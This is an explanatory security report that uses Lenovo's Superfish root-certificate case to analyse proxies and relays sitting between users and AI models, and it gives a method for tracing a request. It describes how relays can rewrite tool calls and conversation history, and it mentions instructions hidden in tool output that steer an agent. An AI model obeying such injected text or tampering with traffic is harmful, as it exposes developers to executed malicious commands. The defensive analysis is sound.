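# Preinstalled root certificates as a threat model for software between users and AI models

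## How certificates establish trust, and how a request reaches an AI model

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind https, encrypts the connection between a program and a server and lets the program check the server's identity. The check relies on root certificates, which a device trusts without further proof. The holder of a root certificate can vouch for the identity of any website. In 2014 and 2015, Lenovo sold laptops with an advertising program, Superfish's VisualDiscovery, that installed its own root certificate and used it to read and alter the owner's encrypted web traffic.

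Much software now sits in a similar position between people and AI models, such as company proxies that inspect traffic and services that forward requests to several model companies. Here, "intermediary" means any such software that can read or change the traffic passing through it. How far the Superfish case applies to intermediaries depends on how a program identifies the server it is connected to and on what a request to a model contains.

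### How a client checks a server

*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current standard, lists three properties that a connection should have. Authentication means that the client (the program that opens the connection) knows which server has answered. Confidentiality means that only the two endpoints can read the data, and integrity means that nobody can change the data without detection. These properties should hold even if an attacker controls the whole network between the endpoints. The endpoints are the programs that opened and answered the connection, and the program that answered need not be run by the company the user has in mind.

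A server shows its identity with a certificate, a small file that ties a name, such as a web address, to a public key. Each public key has a matching private key, a secret number its holder uses to make signatures that anyone can check with the public key. A certification authority, an organisation that vouches for who holds which key, signs the certificate. The client may not already have that authority's public key, so the authority has a certificate too, signed by another authority, and so on. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) explains that such chains are necessary because a client starts with only a limited number of trusted authorities' keys. Those keys are in the root store, the device's or browser's list of trusted root certificates. A root certificate carries only its own signature, which proves nothing about its owner, so the client trusts it only because it is on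 the list.

In TLS 1.3 a new connection opens as follows:

1. The client sends its half of a key exchange. The server replies with the other half, and both sides compute the same secret keys. Encryption covers everything after this point.
2. The server sends its certificate, together with a signature over the whole exchange so far, made with the private key that belongs to the certificate.
3. The client follows the chain of signatures from the certificate up to a root in its root store, compares the name in the certificate with the name it meant to reach, and checks the server's signature.
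4. If everything matches, the client sends a closing message and then its first data.

Popular accounts often put the keys last. In fact the client agrees on keys with an unknown party and learns only afterwards who that party is; what waits for the checks is the client's data. (There is one exception: a client that already shares a key with the server, usually from an earlier connection, may send some data at once.)

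The signature in step 2 stops an impostor from using a copied certificate. Certificates are public, so anyone can copy one, but an impostor can't sign with a private key it doesn't hold. It also can't pass along the real server's signature, because that signature covers the key exchange, and the impostor's exchange with the client differs from its exchange with the real server.

Without the name check, the holder of a valid certificate for one site could pose as any other. *Service Identity in TLS*, from the internet standards body IETF, describes this check as a comparison of the server's "presented identity" with the client's "reference identity". These steps don't determine which roots belong in the store. Rescorla's standard leaves the interpretation of certificates to developers who build software on TLS, and in practice the list of trusted roots is a local setting that differs between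 devices.

### What an added root changes

Every root in the store can certify the same range of names unless someone has deliberately limited it. A 1993 scheme for secure email allowed each authority to certify only names beneath its own, so a company's authority could vouch only for that company's staff and departments. The later standard dropped this rule. Cooper notes that under the later standard, a certificate can limit the names an authority may certify, but the limit is optional.

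Whoever adds an unlimited root to a laptop can therefore issue certificates that the laptop will accept as genuine for a bank, a mail service or an AI company. None of them is involved or notified. Other people's computers will reject anything signed with that root because they don't have it on their lists.

Antivirus programs and company network appliances use this power routinely. Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, describe the arrangement. An installer, or an administrator acting for a whole organisation, puts the product's root certificate into the root store. When the browser then opens a connection to a website, the product answers in the website's place. It generates a certificate for the website's name on the spot, signs it with its own root, and hands it to the browser. This is re-signing. The product then opens a second connection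 to the real website and passes the traffic across:

```
browser ==== encrypted ==== interceptor ==== encrypted ==== website
        certificate signed   (readable      the website's
        by the added root      text)        own certificate
```

The interceptor splits one encrypted connection into two, both of which end at the interceptor. The point where an encrypted connection ends and its content becomes readable is called TLS termination. An eavesdropper on either connection still can't read the traffic, but the interceptor can read all of it and change it before sending it on.

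The browser accepts the interceptor's certificate because the chain ends in the root store, the name matches and the signature is valid. Durumeric and colleagues observe that users are unlikely to notice unless they inspect the chain by hand. Key pinning, by which a website ties itself to particular keys, didn't help in the browsers they studied. The browser also no longer receives the real website's certificate, so whether anyone checks it, and how carefully, depends on the interceptor.

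The same applies to AI software. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a client that carries out actions a model requests and sends back the results. Anthropic says that Claude Code by default trusts both the operating system's root store and a bundled set of roots from Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox. An inspection proxy, which an employer, school or security product uses to decrypt traffic with an added root, therefore needs no further setup once its root is in the system store. Users can restrict Claude Code to the bundled set, but if they don't, a root that somebody installed years ago to filter web pages can also expose their conversations with a model.

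An intermediary can get the same access without an added root. A relay is a service that the user configures the client to call instead of the provider, the company that runs the model. The relay presents a genuine certificate in its own name, which passes the client's checks because the client is configured to connect to that name. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the relay ends the client's TLS connection and opens a separate one to the provider, so it has the prompt, the response and every tool input and output in plain text. The diagram above still applies, with a different certificate on the left. The relay can read as much as Superfish could, but a search of the laptop for suspicious roots won't reveal it.

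### What a request to a model contains

A request to a model is a structured text message that the client sends to the provider over https. It usually opens with a system prompt, which gives standing instructions from whoever built the client. OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes the system prompt as a message inserted into the model's context, the text from which the model produces its answer. The conversation so far follows as a series of messages. The request may also list tools that the model can ask the client to use. Each tool definition has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts. Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tools perform.

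According to the same primer, Anthropic's interface is stateless, so the client sends the full history with every request. Earlier turns labeled as the model's need not have come from the model. OpenAI also lets a client refer to a stored earlier response. When the client does resend the full history, an intermediary that can edit the request can change earlier turns as well as the newest one, including turns attributed to the model.

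A model's answer may be prose, or it may contain a tool call, which is a structured instruction for the client to do something. OpenAI's *Function calling* gives a small example. The client sends the question "what is the weather in Paris?" and the definition of a weather tool. The model returns a tool call with the tool's name and the location Paris, and the client's own code looks up the weather. The client then sends a second request with the tool definition, the original question, the tool call and the tool result (25 degrees), and the model replies with a sentence for the user. An intermediary between the client and the model would handle four messages in this exchange, two in each direction.

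A coding agent repeats the loop until the model stops returning tool calls. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), a relay between the agent and the model can read system prompts, material from the developer's code repository, tool specifications and the contents of tool calls.

### Why an altered tool call matters more than altered prose

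Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only produces a structured request and never runs anything itself. The client's code carries out the request for most tools, though Anthropic runs a few, such as web search, on its own servers. A person who reads altered prose may find it odd and check it, but an altered tool call goes to a program that executes it. Xie and colleagues add that a rewritten call can fit the tool's schema exactly, that the client never receives the original, and that a coding agent runs commands with the same authority as the developer who started it.

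If a person had to approve each command, someone would read it before it ran, but many people switch approval off. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) observed 440 coding-agent sessions through decoy relays and found 401 already running in a mode that lets the agent act without asking. These users may be less careful than most, since their traffic had ended up at a stranger's badly secured relay.

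Altered tool calls and altered prose differ in danger only by degree. The harm from an altered call depends on what the tool can reach, and changing a weather lookup does very little. Altered prose can be dangerous where people act on it directly, such as advice on medicine doses. An intermediary can also leave the tool call alone and change the request, so that the model itself writes a bad call. Still, good engineering practice is to put consequential content in tool calls. Anthropic advises developers that if their code extracts a decision from the model's prose, that decision should have been a tool call.

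### Threat models and the end-to-end argument

A threat model names the assets to protect (such as source code, passwords and the commands that an agent runs), the parties involved, what the adversary among them can do, and the assumptions of the analysis. In Xie and colleagues' threat model for relays, the parties are a client, the relay's operator and the providers, and the operator is the adversary. The operator wants to tamper with tool calls or steal secrets, and can run any code on the relay, read and write its databases, watch all network traffic and choose which provider account serves a request. Xie and colleagues assume that the provider and the model are honest, and they don't consider a model that produces a harmful tool call unprompted. Their remedy puts part of the relay in an enclave, a part of the processor that hardware isolates from the operator, so they must also assume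 that this hardware is sound.

Rescorla's TLS standard also has a threat model, but its adversary controls the network between two endpoints. TLS does not protect data from the endpoints themselves, because the data is meant for them. A relay is an endpoint of both connections, so an organisation can use TLS on every link and still have no defence against its own relay.

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) described a milder form of this problem in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. They argued that some functions need the knowledge and help of the applications at the two ends, so the network between them cannot complete the job alone. Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The file can be damaged by the disk, by faulty software on either machine, or by the network, and a perfect network removes only the last of these dangers. The receiving program therefore has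 to read back its stored copy and compute a checksum, a short number derived from the contents, to compare with the original's. Once it does so, a more reliable network saves some repeat attempts but does not affect whether the final copy is right.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a case at M.I.T. in which a checksum protected data on each hop from one gateway to the next. Programmers assumed this meant that files arrived intact, but nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The source files of an operating system passed through it repeatedly, and some were corrupted. Their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

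TLS on either side of a relay resembles those per-hop checksums, but the M.I.T. gateway was faulty, whereas a relay may alter messages deliberately. A plain checksum catches accidental errors, but a relay that alters a message can also compute a new checksum for it. End-to-end verification, in which the two outermost parties check that a message arrived as sent, therefore has to use something the relay lacks, such as a private key that only the provider holds.

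Saltzer and colleagues make the same argument about secrecy. If the network encrypts the data, the applications must trust it with the keys, the data is exposed between the network and the receiving application, and the application must still check that the message is authentic. All three points apply to a relay. TLS on the separate links still protects the data from everyone else on the network.

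"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" does not specify where the ends are, and it warns that identifying them takes care. In a live telephone call, the listener can ask the speaker to repeat something, so it is better for the network to deliver slightly damaged sound promptly than to delay it for repair. Someone listening to a recorded message cannot ask, so accuracy is worth a delay. For a request to a model, the natural ends are the provider's service and the client that acts on the answer. But an employer's proxy might deliberately remove customers' names from prompts, and a strict check between the client and the provider would flag that change just as it would flag a hostile one. An employer who wants both the proxy's changes and the check has to decide which changes the proxy may make and treat the proxy as an end for those changes. Answers coming back through a relay had a more basic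 problem, because Liu and colleagues found that, as of April 2026, no provider enforced any cryptographic integrity check between the client and the model.

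## What Superfish did and what went wrong

Superfish was a Californian company that made visual search software. Given a picture of a sofa, its program looked for similar sofas on sale elsewhere. When the owner's cursor passed over a product picture on a shopping site, the version on Lenovo's laptops, VisualDiscovery, covered part of the page with ads for similar products from Superfish's retail partners. Many shopping pages use https, so Superfish needed a way to put ads into encrypted pages.

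In 2017 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought a case against Lenovo. Its complaint, *In the Matter of Lenovo (United States) Inc*, gives the fullest account of how the software got onto the laptops. Bloomberg Law reported that Lenovo settled on a no-fault basis, so the FTC never had to prove its allegations. The technical faults are better established than who told whom what, because independent researchers had found them in February 2015 and Lenovo had conceded the main ones.

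### Why the software intercepted everything

Superfish already had an ad program called WindowShopper. Lenovo asked for several changes, and according to the FTC the most significant was that the ads had to appear in multiple browsers, including any that the owner installed later. WindowShopper's way of delivering ads couldn't do that, so Superfish licensed a tool from Komodia, an Israeli company that sold components to other software makers. The tool ran on the laptop between every browser and the network. It added a root certificate to Windows and used it to re-sign websites' certificates.

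The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called this design amateurish. EFF (2015) suggested a browser extension as a safer, though still risky, alternative, because an extension leaves the browser to check certificates itself. But an extension has to be installed in each browser separately, and Lenovo wanted ads to reach even browsers that users had not yet installed. That requirement probably did more than anything else to determine the security design.

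Superfish told Lenovo that it was using the Komodia tool and warned that antivirus companies might flag or block the software. The FTC alleges that Lenovo approved the tool without requesting or reviewing any further information. Lenovo could probably have caught the problem most easily at this point, by asking Superfish why antivirus companies might object.

Lenovo seems to have worried about the program's reputation. The Idaho Attorney General's *State of Idaho v. Lenovo (United States) Inc*, a state complaint that largely follows the FTC's, adds that Lenovo knew of online reviews describing WindowShopper as malware and responded by asking Superfish for a new name. *In re Lenovo Adware Litigation* (2016), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, summarises the allegations of laptop buyers who sued both companies. The buyers alleged that some senior Lenovo executives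 had voiced concerns after seeing demonstrations, but that the two companies still reached a profit-sharing agreement in June 2014.

### From first sale to settlement

Most of the dates below come from the FTC. The January entry comes from Lenovo's advisory *SuperFish Vulnerability* (2015), and eWeek's *Lenovo Now Acknowledges Superfish Adware Risks* reports the company's change of position in February.

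| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2014 | Lenovo begins selling laptops with VisualDiscovery in the United States. |
| September 2014 | A security researcher reports problems with https sites to Lenovo. |
| December 2014 | Lenovo begins installing a second version, which has no root certificate and leaves https sites alone. |
| January 2015 | Superfish switches off the servers behind the software. |
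| 19 February 2015 | Researchers publish the security flaws. Lenovo says it has found no evidence to support the concerns. |
| 20 February 2015 | The US government issues a public warning. Lenovo admits the risk and, on or about this date, stops shipping the laptops. |
| June 2015 | Shops are still selling some affected laptops, including some with the first version. |
| September 2017 | The FTC and 32 states announce a settlement with Lenovo. |

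Other accounts differ by a month on some dates, but this doesn't change the order of events. Lenovo's advisory and CISA's 20 February warning, *Lenovo Superfish Adware Vulnerable to HTTPS Spoofing*, date the first shipments to September 2014. The buyers' lawsuit, relying on Lenovo's account, dates the second version to November.

The September report matters most for judging Lenovo. The buyers' lawsuit also describes a mid-September complaint from an IT manager at a major bank, who said that the program was inserting a fake root certificate and intercepting secure communications. If that is accurate, Lenovo had been told what was wrong within weeks of the first sales, five months before the public learned of it. Its remedy, the second version, protected only people who bought a laptop with it installed. Lenovo did not update laptops that had the first version, and it kept shipping them. Over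 750,000 people in the United States bought a laptop with VisualDiscovery, and more than half got the first version, so at least 375,000 received the root certificate.

Lenovo's advisory described the January server shutdown as disabling Superfish on every product in the market. At best, the shutdown stopped the ads. It left the root certificate and its private key on the laptops. The buyers also submitted evidence that VisualDiscovery kept running after the shutdown.

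### Access to every site, for the sake of shopping pages

VisualDiscovery needed product pictures and a little of the text around them. To get these, it decrypted the traffic to every website the owner visited. According to the FTC, this gave the software access to login details, Social Security numbers, financial account information, medical information and web-based email.

VisualDiscovery sent Superfish a much narrower set of data: the addresses of the pages visited, the text beside images on shopping sites, the name of the shop, the laptop's network address and an identifier unique to the laptop. The FTC doesn't allege that Superfish collected passwords or emails, but it does allege that Superfish could have begun collecting more at any time. Even the narrower set could be sensitive, because web addresses often contain search terms and the identifier tied them all to one laptop.

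Even an honest description of the data Superfish collected would have given an owner little idea of the risk. The software's position in the connection determined what it could read, and Superfish could change what the software sent without changing the certificate or asking the owner.

### What owners could find out, and what opting out did

Lenovo did not tell buyers about VisualDiscovery before purchase, although the Idaho Attorney General notes that it did disclose other preinstalled software, such as McAfee's security program. VisualDiscovery ran constantly in the background, with no icon on the desktop or in the applications tray and no entry in the main list of programs. Owners could find it only on the Control Panel page for removing software.

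The first time an owner visited a shopping site, a pop-up window appeared with a notice that the browser was "enabled with VisualDiscovery" and a promise of similar products and the best prices. The owner could opt out through a small link at the bottom, but closing the window or clicking anywhere else on the screen counted as agreement. Neither the window nor the privacy policy and licence agreement it linked to mentioned the interception.

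The browser showed no warning either, since the re-signed certificates passed its checks. People noticed when something broke. One owner could not log on to his employer's private network because it didn't recognise the Superfish certificate. According to the *Los Angeles Times*' *Has PC maker Lenovo committed the ultimate breach of customer security?* (2015), a Google engineer was among the first to raise the alarm, after he saw the program interfering with his bank's page on a new laptop.

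The opt-out was a separate failure from the poor notice, because it would have misled even someone who fully understood the pop-up. Clicking the link stopped the ads, but VisualDiscovery kept decrypting and re-encrypting all the owner's traffic. In one respect, owners who opted out were worse off than those who didn't, because the ads had been the only everyday sign of the program.

### Poor checking of the real site's certificate

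An interceptor that re-signs a website's certificate has to check the real certificate itself. The FTC says VisualDiscovery didn't adequately verify certificates before replacing them, so browsers gave no warning when users visited potentially fake sites.

Filippo Valsorda, a security researcher, examined the Komodia engine that week. His *Komodia/Superfish SSL Validation is broken* reports that when a certificate failed validation, the engine did try to pass the failure on so that the browser would show a warning. But the signal covered only part of the certificate, so the browser accepted some invalid certificates and displayed its usual padlock. Valsorda also noted that the engine used obsolete cryptography on its connection to the website, which the browser cannot inspect.

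There is evidence that this happened outside the laboratory. EFF's Decentralized SSL Observatory gathered the certificates seen by Firefox users who had installed an EFF extension. In this collection, EFF found over 1,600 entries for certificates that Komodia's engine should have rejected but had caused browsers to accept. The certificates were for sites including Google's mail and account pages, Yahoo's login page, Amazon, several banks and insurers, and superfish.com.

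EFF acknowledged that some of the sites in these entries probably had certificates that were invalid for ordinary reasons, such as a configuration error, but thought it unlikely that all of them did. The entries are therefore evidence that the warnings failed for real users, but not that an attacker was behind any particular entry. The FTC later cited EFF's work as evidence about Lenovo owners. However, EFF's search covered any product built on Komodia's engine, and found five that nobody had yet linked to Komodia, so it is unclear how many of the 1,600 entries came from Lenovo laptops.

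### One private key on every laptop

Every laptop with the first version of the software had the same root certificate and the same private key, which was stored alongside the software. The FTC says researchers obtained the key in less than an hour. Anyone with the key could issue a certificate for any website, and all the affected laptops would accept it. By then, EFF had seen 44,000 Superfish certificates, all signed by the same root.

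This let any stranger who got between the laptop and a website intercept the connection, without help from Superfish or access to the laptop. Virus Bulletin's *Lenovo laptops pre-installed with software that adds its own root CA certificate* (2015) gives the example of someone running a public Wi-Fi network. Until then, the interceptor the owner had to worry about was Superfish, an identifiable company with customers to lose.

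Superfish needed both a different key for each installation and proper certificate checking, and it had neither. Virus Bulletin pointed out that separate keys would have kept the exposure fairly small, but they would not have fixed the checking. Valsorda stressed that an attacker could exploit the bad checking without any key, and without knowing which Komodia product the victim had. Ordinary checking would not have caught a certificate made with the stolen key either, because the laptop trusted the root that had signed it.

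It is much less certain that criminals ever used the shared key than that it exposed buyers to attack. On 20 February 2015 Virus Bulletin knew of no reports of abuse but warned that abuse would be hard to detect. The FTC mentions consumers who complained of fraudulent bank and card activity within months of buying their laptops, but bank fraud is common and the FTC doesn't trace any of it to VisualDiscovery. In the buyers' lawsuit, the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that the risk of a future breach was too speculative to sue over, and Lenovo argued that the buyers had not alleged any hacking incident. Superfish is good evidence of how far one bad root can expose people, but it is not a known case of mass theft.

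The same court did let the buyers pursue claims over privacy and over the software's effect on their laptops' performance, where the harm was easier to show. In Superfish's own test, according to the FTC, VisualDiscovery slowed uploads by about 125 percent. This makes sense as an increase in upload time, since speed cannot fall by more than 100 percent. An upload that takes 2.25 times as long loses about 56 percent of its speed, which is close to the buyers' figure of up to 55 percent.

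### A root that outlived the program

The CERT Coordination Center, which collects and publishes reports of software flaws, warned in *Komodia Redirector with SSL Digestor fails to properly validate SSL* (2015) that uninstalling an affected application leaves its root certificate in place. Many antivirus products could also remove VisualDiscovery, but Virus Bulletin cautioned that a laptop was still vulnerable as long as the certificate stayed on it.

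Uninstalling Superfish removed the Komodia engine, so the browser went back to checking websites' real certificates and the engine's faulty checks no longer mattered. But the browser still trusted the Superfish root, and by then anyone could obtain its private key. An owner who had deleted the program could reasonably believe the problem was solved, and had no reason to look through a list of certificates. Lenovo's removal tool, released after the flaws became public, deleted both the program and the root.

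### Three companies, none of which reviewed the whole

*Superfish points fingers over ad software security flaws* (Bailey, 2015) reported that Superfish's chief executive, Adi Pinhas, said the company's own code was safe and that its supplier, Komodia, had unintentionally introduced the flaw. Komodia's chief executive declined to comment. Techdirt's *Superfish Keeps Digging Deeper And Deeper Hole* (2015) argued that even if Komodia wrote the faulty code, Superfish chose to use it and missed the fault in testing.

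Lenovo was more frank after it changed its position. "We just flat-out missed it on this one," its chief technology officer, Peter Hortensius, said in an interview quoted in BGR's *Lenovo Finally Admits Its Sleazy Adware Ploy Put Its Own Customers At Risk*. Lenovo had carried out an engineering review, which, according to Windows Central's *Lenovo CTO says company 'messed up' enabling Superfish on its laptops*, made sure that the tool did not store customer information and that users could opt out. A reviewer could answer both of these data-collection questions favourably and still miss the interception. The opt-out check was also weak if the FTC is right that opting out stopped only the ads.

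According to the FTC, Lenovo had no written security standards for third-party software on its laptops. It didn't ask about Superfish's security practices or testing, didn't require reasonable security in the contract, didn't adequately test the program before installing it, and didn't properly train the employees who tested such software. The FTC says that readily available and fairly inexpensive measures would have revealed the flaws. Virus Bulletin was more forgiving, accepting that nobody can be certain third-party software is harmless, but it thought Lenovo should have detected the installation of a root certificate. That standard seems fair, because a reviewer who compared the root store before and after installing VisualDiscovery would have seen the new entry and could have asked what it was for without understanding Komodia's code.

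Other companies had also bought from Komodia. The CERT Coordination Center listed 12 vendors as affected. Besides Komodia, Superfish and Lenovo, they included makers of parental controls, antivirus software and a privacy tool. The private keys appeared to differ between products, but the same methods recovered each one. One vendor, Lavasoft, had decided weeks before the news broke to drop the feature that relied on Komodia's engine. It then found the compromised component still in the release it had published on 18 February, one day before the flaws became public.

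Komodia wasn't the only company to get certificate checking wrong. EFF also described PrivDog, a program marketed as a privacy tool that replaced ads with ones from what it called a trusted partner. Some versions re-signed every certificate they received, valid or not.

### What the FTC charged

The FTC brought three charges against Lenovo. It alleged that Lenovo deceived buyers by promoting VisualDiscovery's shopping features without disclosing the interception and data collection. It also alleged that Lenovo acted unfairly by preinstalling software that intercepted traffic without adequate notice or informed consent, and by failing to assess the security risks of third-party software. In the settlement, Lenovo accepted 20 years of obligations on preinstalled software (FTC, 2017).

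The FTC bases its charge about preinstalling the software on the missing notice, the useless opt-out and the disruption to owners' internet use, not on the shared key or the bad certificate checking. On the FTC's theory, VisualDiscovery could still have been unlawful with a separate key for each laptop and perfect certificate checking if owners hadn't known about it and agreed to it.

The two commissioners who voted on the case agreed about the interception but disagreed about the ads. Terrell McSweeny wanted the case to also allege that Lenovo had deceived buyers by not disclosing that the program injected ads and slowed browsing. Ohlhausen (2017), in *Statement of Acting Chairman Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, answered that Lenovo had disclosed the advertising, if poorly, and that people expect advertising software to be intrusive. But in her view, the interception disabled a critical security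 feature of the browser and so made VisualDiscovery unfit for its intended use, which a seller has to disclose.

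## Finding the intermediaries and comparing them with Superfish

Lenovo missed the interception when it reviewed VisualDiscovery, so an assessor of an AI deployment should first establish where each program sits in the connection and what it can read there. To do this, the assessor follows a single request from the keyboard to the model and back, and marks every point where its text is readable.

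### Following a request

On an ordinary laptop the trace goes like this:

1. List the software that handles the text before the client encrypts it, or after the client decrypts the answer.
2. Find the address that the client really calls. If it isn't the provider's, it probably belongs to a relay or to the company that makes the application.
3. See who signed the certificate that arrives for that address. If the chain ends in a root that an employer or a security product added, the traffic is readable there too.
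4. Ask whoever runs each readable point where it sends the request next, and what it adds, removes or keeps. Repeat this until the trail reaches the provider.
5. Follow the answer back, and then follow each tool call to wherever the client carries it out.

The assessor can do the first three steps on the device, but the fourth depends on what the operators are willing to disclose. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, point out that a relay's customers can inspect its answers and their own account records, but usually not what it forwards. If several intermediaries handle a request, the final answer may reveal a problem without showing which of them caused it. Anthropic also tells companies that run relays that its client, Claude Code, treats the relay as Anthropic's own service and can't tell where the relay forwards requests. A trace should therefore label everything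 beyond the first relay as hearsay.

For the second step, Claude Code's status screen is a better source than developers, who may not know whether they use a relay. According to Anthropic, an administrator can distribute a relay's address and credential so that Claude Code picks them up at startup, without the developer setting anything. The status screen shows the base URL, the address where requests go, only if someone has set a relay.

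A trace of one session may not describe the next session on the same machine. Claude Code can run agents in the background under a supervising process that inherits its settings from whichever terminal window started it, so a relay address set in another window may not reach those agents. The desktop app ignores that setting and reads its own configuration. Anthropic says the version of the desktop app for third-party providers has three parts that make network connections, and that they don't all find a company's proxy in the same way. The assessor therefore has to repeat the trace for each way people start the product.

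### The kinds of intermediary

The table gives the usual case for each kind. The last column says whether the client's certificate check would reveal the intermediary.

| Intermediary | Who installs it | Who knows of it | What it reads | What it can change | Does the check reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preinstalled assistant | Device maker | The owner, if the maker said so | What the owner gives it, and sometimes the screen or files | What it sends on and what it displays | No, it works outside the connection |
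| Browser extension | User or employer | Whoever installed it | Pages it has permission to read, including chats | The same pages | No, it works on decrypted text |
| Security product with its own root | User, employer or device maker | Whoever installed it, though perhaps not that it decrypts | Traffic from programs that accept its root | Requests and answers | No, but its root shows in the chain |
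| Inspection proxy | Employer or school | IT staff, and others if told | The same, for every managed device | Requests and answers | No, but its root shows in the chain |
| Relay | Developer or administrator | Whoever set the address | Every request sent to it, and the answers | Requests, answers and the choice of model | No, its certificate is genuine |
| Application operator's server | The application's maker | The maker, and users who read its documentation | Everything the user submits | Instructions, history and answers | No, it is the server the application means to reach |
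| Proxy in front of tools | Developer, administrator or tool supplier | Whoever set it up | Inputs and results of those tools | The same inputs and results | No, the tools have separate connections |

None of the seven normally makes the certificate check fail. The exception is a client that accepts only its own bundled roots. It would refuse a re-signed certificate, and the connection would break.

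Software on the device can be harder to classify than anything on the network. A browser extension with permission to read a chat page sees the prompt as the user types it and the answer after the browser has decrypted it, so even a perfectly secure connection to the provider hides neither from it. The useful evidence is the extension's list of permissions. Permissions are also the useful evidence for a preinstalled assistant, which may be the client in one conversation and, if it can read the screen, an observer in another.

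#### The application's own servers

A chat or coding application may put its own instructions before the user's words, filter the answer, or replace the older part of a long conversation with a summary. The model then answers text that the user never saw. This is normal product design and often why the product works well, but the trace should include the application operator's code, which assessors may overlook because people don't think of it as an intermediary.

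Many applications let users supply their own account key for a provider, an arrangement called "bring your own key". Requests made with such a key don't always go directly to the provider, though the name suggests they do. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, routes all requests through its own servers to build the final prompt, even when the user has supplied a key. The user's key is sent to Cursor with every request, although Cursor says it doesn't keep it. Cursor's promise of zero data retention doesn't cover requests made with a user's own key, so someone who supplies a key for privacy may lose that protection.

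Setting a custom address doesn't remove Cursor's servers from the path either. In *How to use cursor directly with only my model API?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user who had set up a private model server saw in a network monitor that the laptop was sending no requests to it. The reply confirmed that requests went to Cursor first and that this couldn't be avoided. LiteLLM, which makes widely used relay software, warns its customers that a relay serving Cursor must be reachable from the internet, because the calls come from Cursor's servers and not from the user's machine. A company that had meant to keep its relay inside its own network would have to expose it to use it with Cursor.

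The path can depend on which key the user enters. Raycast, a launcher application with an AI assistant, processes requests made with an Anthropic, Google or OpenAI key on its own servers, where it also does some "final prompt management". Requests made with a key for OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, go straight to OpenRouter. Two colleagues using the same application can therefore have different intermediaries without seeing any difference on the screen.

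#### Proxies in front of tools

An agent's tools may run on other companies' servers, which the client reaches over separate connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for these connections. In the desktop product described above, the app and the agent inside it each make MCP connections, so a trace of only the model's traffic would miss both sets.

A proxy in front of one tool sees much less than a relay does, since it gets only that tool's inputs and results, not the rest of the conversation. But it can affect more than it sees, because the client puts each result into the next request to the model. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* notes that instructions hidden in a tool's output can change what the model does next. An altered calendar result could thus lead to a bad call to the email tool.

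### A coding agent behind an inspection proxy and a relay

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to find out why a test is failing. The company has put its inspection proxy's root on every laptop, and the developer has pointed Claude Code at a relay that another firm runs. The request crosses three encrypted connections and is readable in four places:

```
Claude Code ==(1)== inspection proxy ==(2)== relay ==(3)== Anthropic
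 readable               readable            readable       readable
```

| Connection | Certificate presented | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One in the relay's name, signed with the company's root | Claude Code |
| 2 | The relay's own | The inspection proxy |
| 3 | Anthropic's | The relay |

All three checks can succeed even though Claude Code never receives Anthropic's certificate, or even the relay's real one. It has to rely on two other parties to have checked those certificates properly.

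The model returns a command to run the test, and Claude Code sends the output back in its next request. If the failing test prints a database password, both intermediaries receive it, though nobody typed it.

The order of the hops affects what each party's logs are evidence of. If the relay changed the command on its way back, the inspection proxy would record the changed version, because that is what it received. The proxy's log is good evidence of what reached the company's network, but someone who wanted to establish what the model wrote would need Anthropic's own record of the answer.

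Some of the agent's traffic bypasses the relay. Claude Code checks a web page's domain directly with Anthropic before fetching the page. Version checks and usage statistics also travel outside the relay, and Anthropic says the check for whether a faster mode is available never appears in a relay's logs. So an assessor who finds connections to Anthropic in the company's network log can't conclude that the prompts went there directly.

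On the laptop, the status screen would show the relay's address. It also has a row for a proxy, but that row shows only an address that somebody has configured, and none of the rows Anthropic describes lists the roots in the system's store. If the company's network diverts traffic to an inspection proxy without any setting on the laptop, the screen would probably not show it, but the certificate on connection 1 would.

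### How common relays are

Published figures mostly count relay software and the applications that can use it, which is easier than counting the traffic through relays. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter. A custom endpoint made sense for 25 of them, all interactive agents or chat front ends, and 23 of those accept the user's own credentials or a custom endpoint.

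The 23 out of 25 applications that accept a custom endpoint are 92 percent of the sample, but applications appear in OpenRouter's rankings because people already use them with a relay, so the sample leans towards those that allow one. Accepting a custom endpoint is also different from using it. According to the same paper's abstract, roughly 88 percent of mainstream agents use the arrangement. That figure doesn't match 23 out of 25, and the survey can't show how many agents use a custom endpoint. The survey does support the narrower conclusion that an assessor should expect popular agents to have the setting and should check what it contains.

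Download figures suggest that many people use these intermediaries. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* reports more than 240 million downloads of LiteLLM from Docker Hub, a library of ready-to-run software, and 1.25 million of New API, another relay program. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so neither figure is a count of users. OpenRouter offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers.

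Organisations have ordinary reasons to run relays. Anthropic lists keeping the provider's key off developers' machines, tracking usage, enforcing budgets, logging requests for compliance and switching providers without changing each laptop. Individuals, according to Wu and colleagues, use them for lower prices, convenient payment or models that aren't available in their region. These situations differ for the assessor because the employer operates an organisation's relay, while a stranger offering low prices may operate the one an individual uses.

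### From permission to read to power to rewrite

Luo and colleagues argue that a relay is a security problem even when the user chose it on purpose. A relay has to read a request to know where to send it, so the user lets it decrypt the traffic. But whoever holds the decrypted text can also replace it before encrypting it again. The user therefore gives up integrity as well as confidentiality towards the relay, though they agreed only to give up confidentiality.

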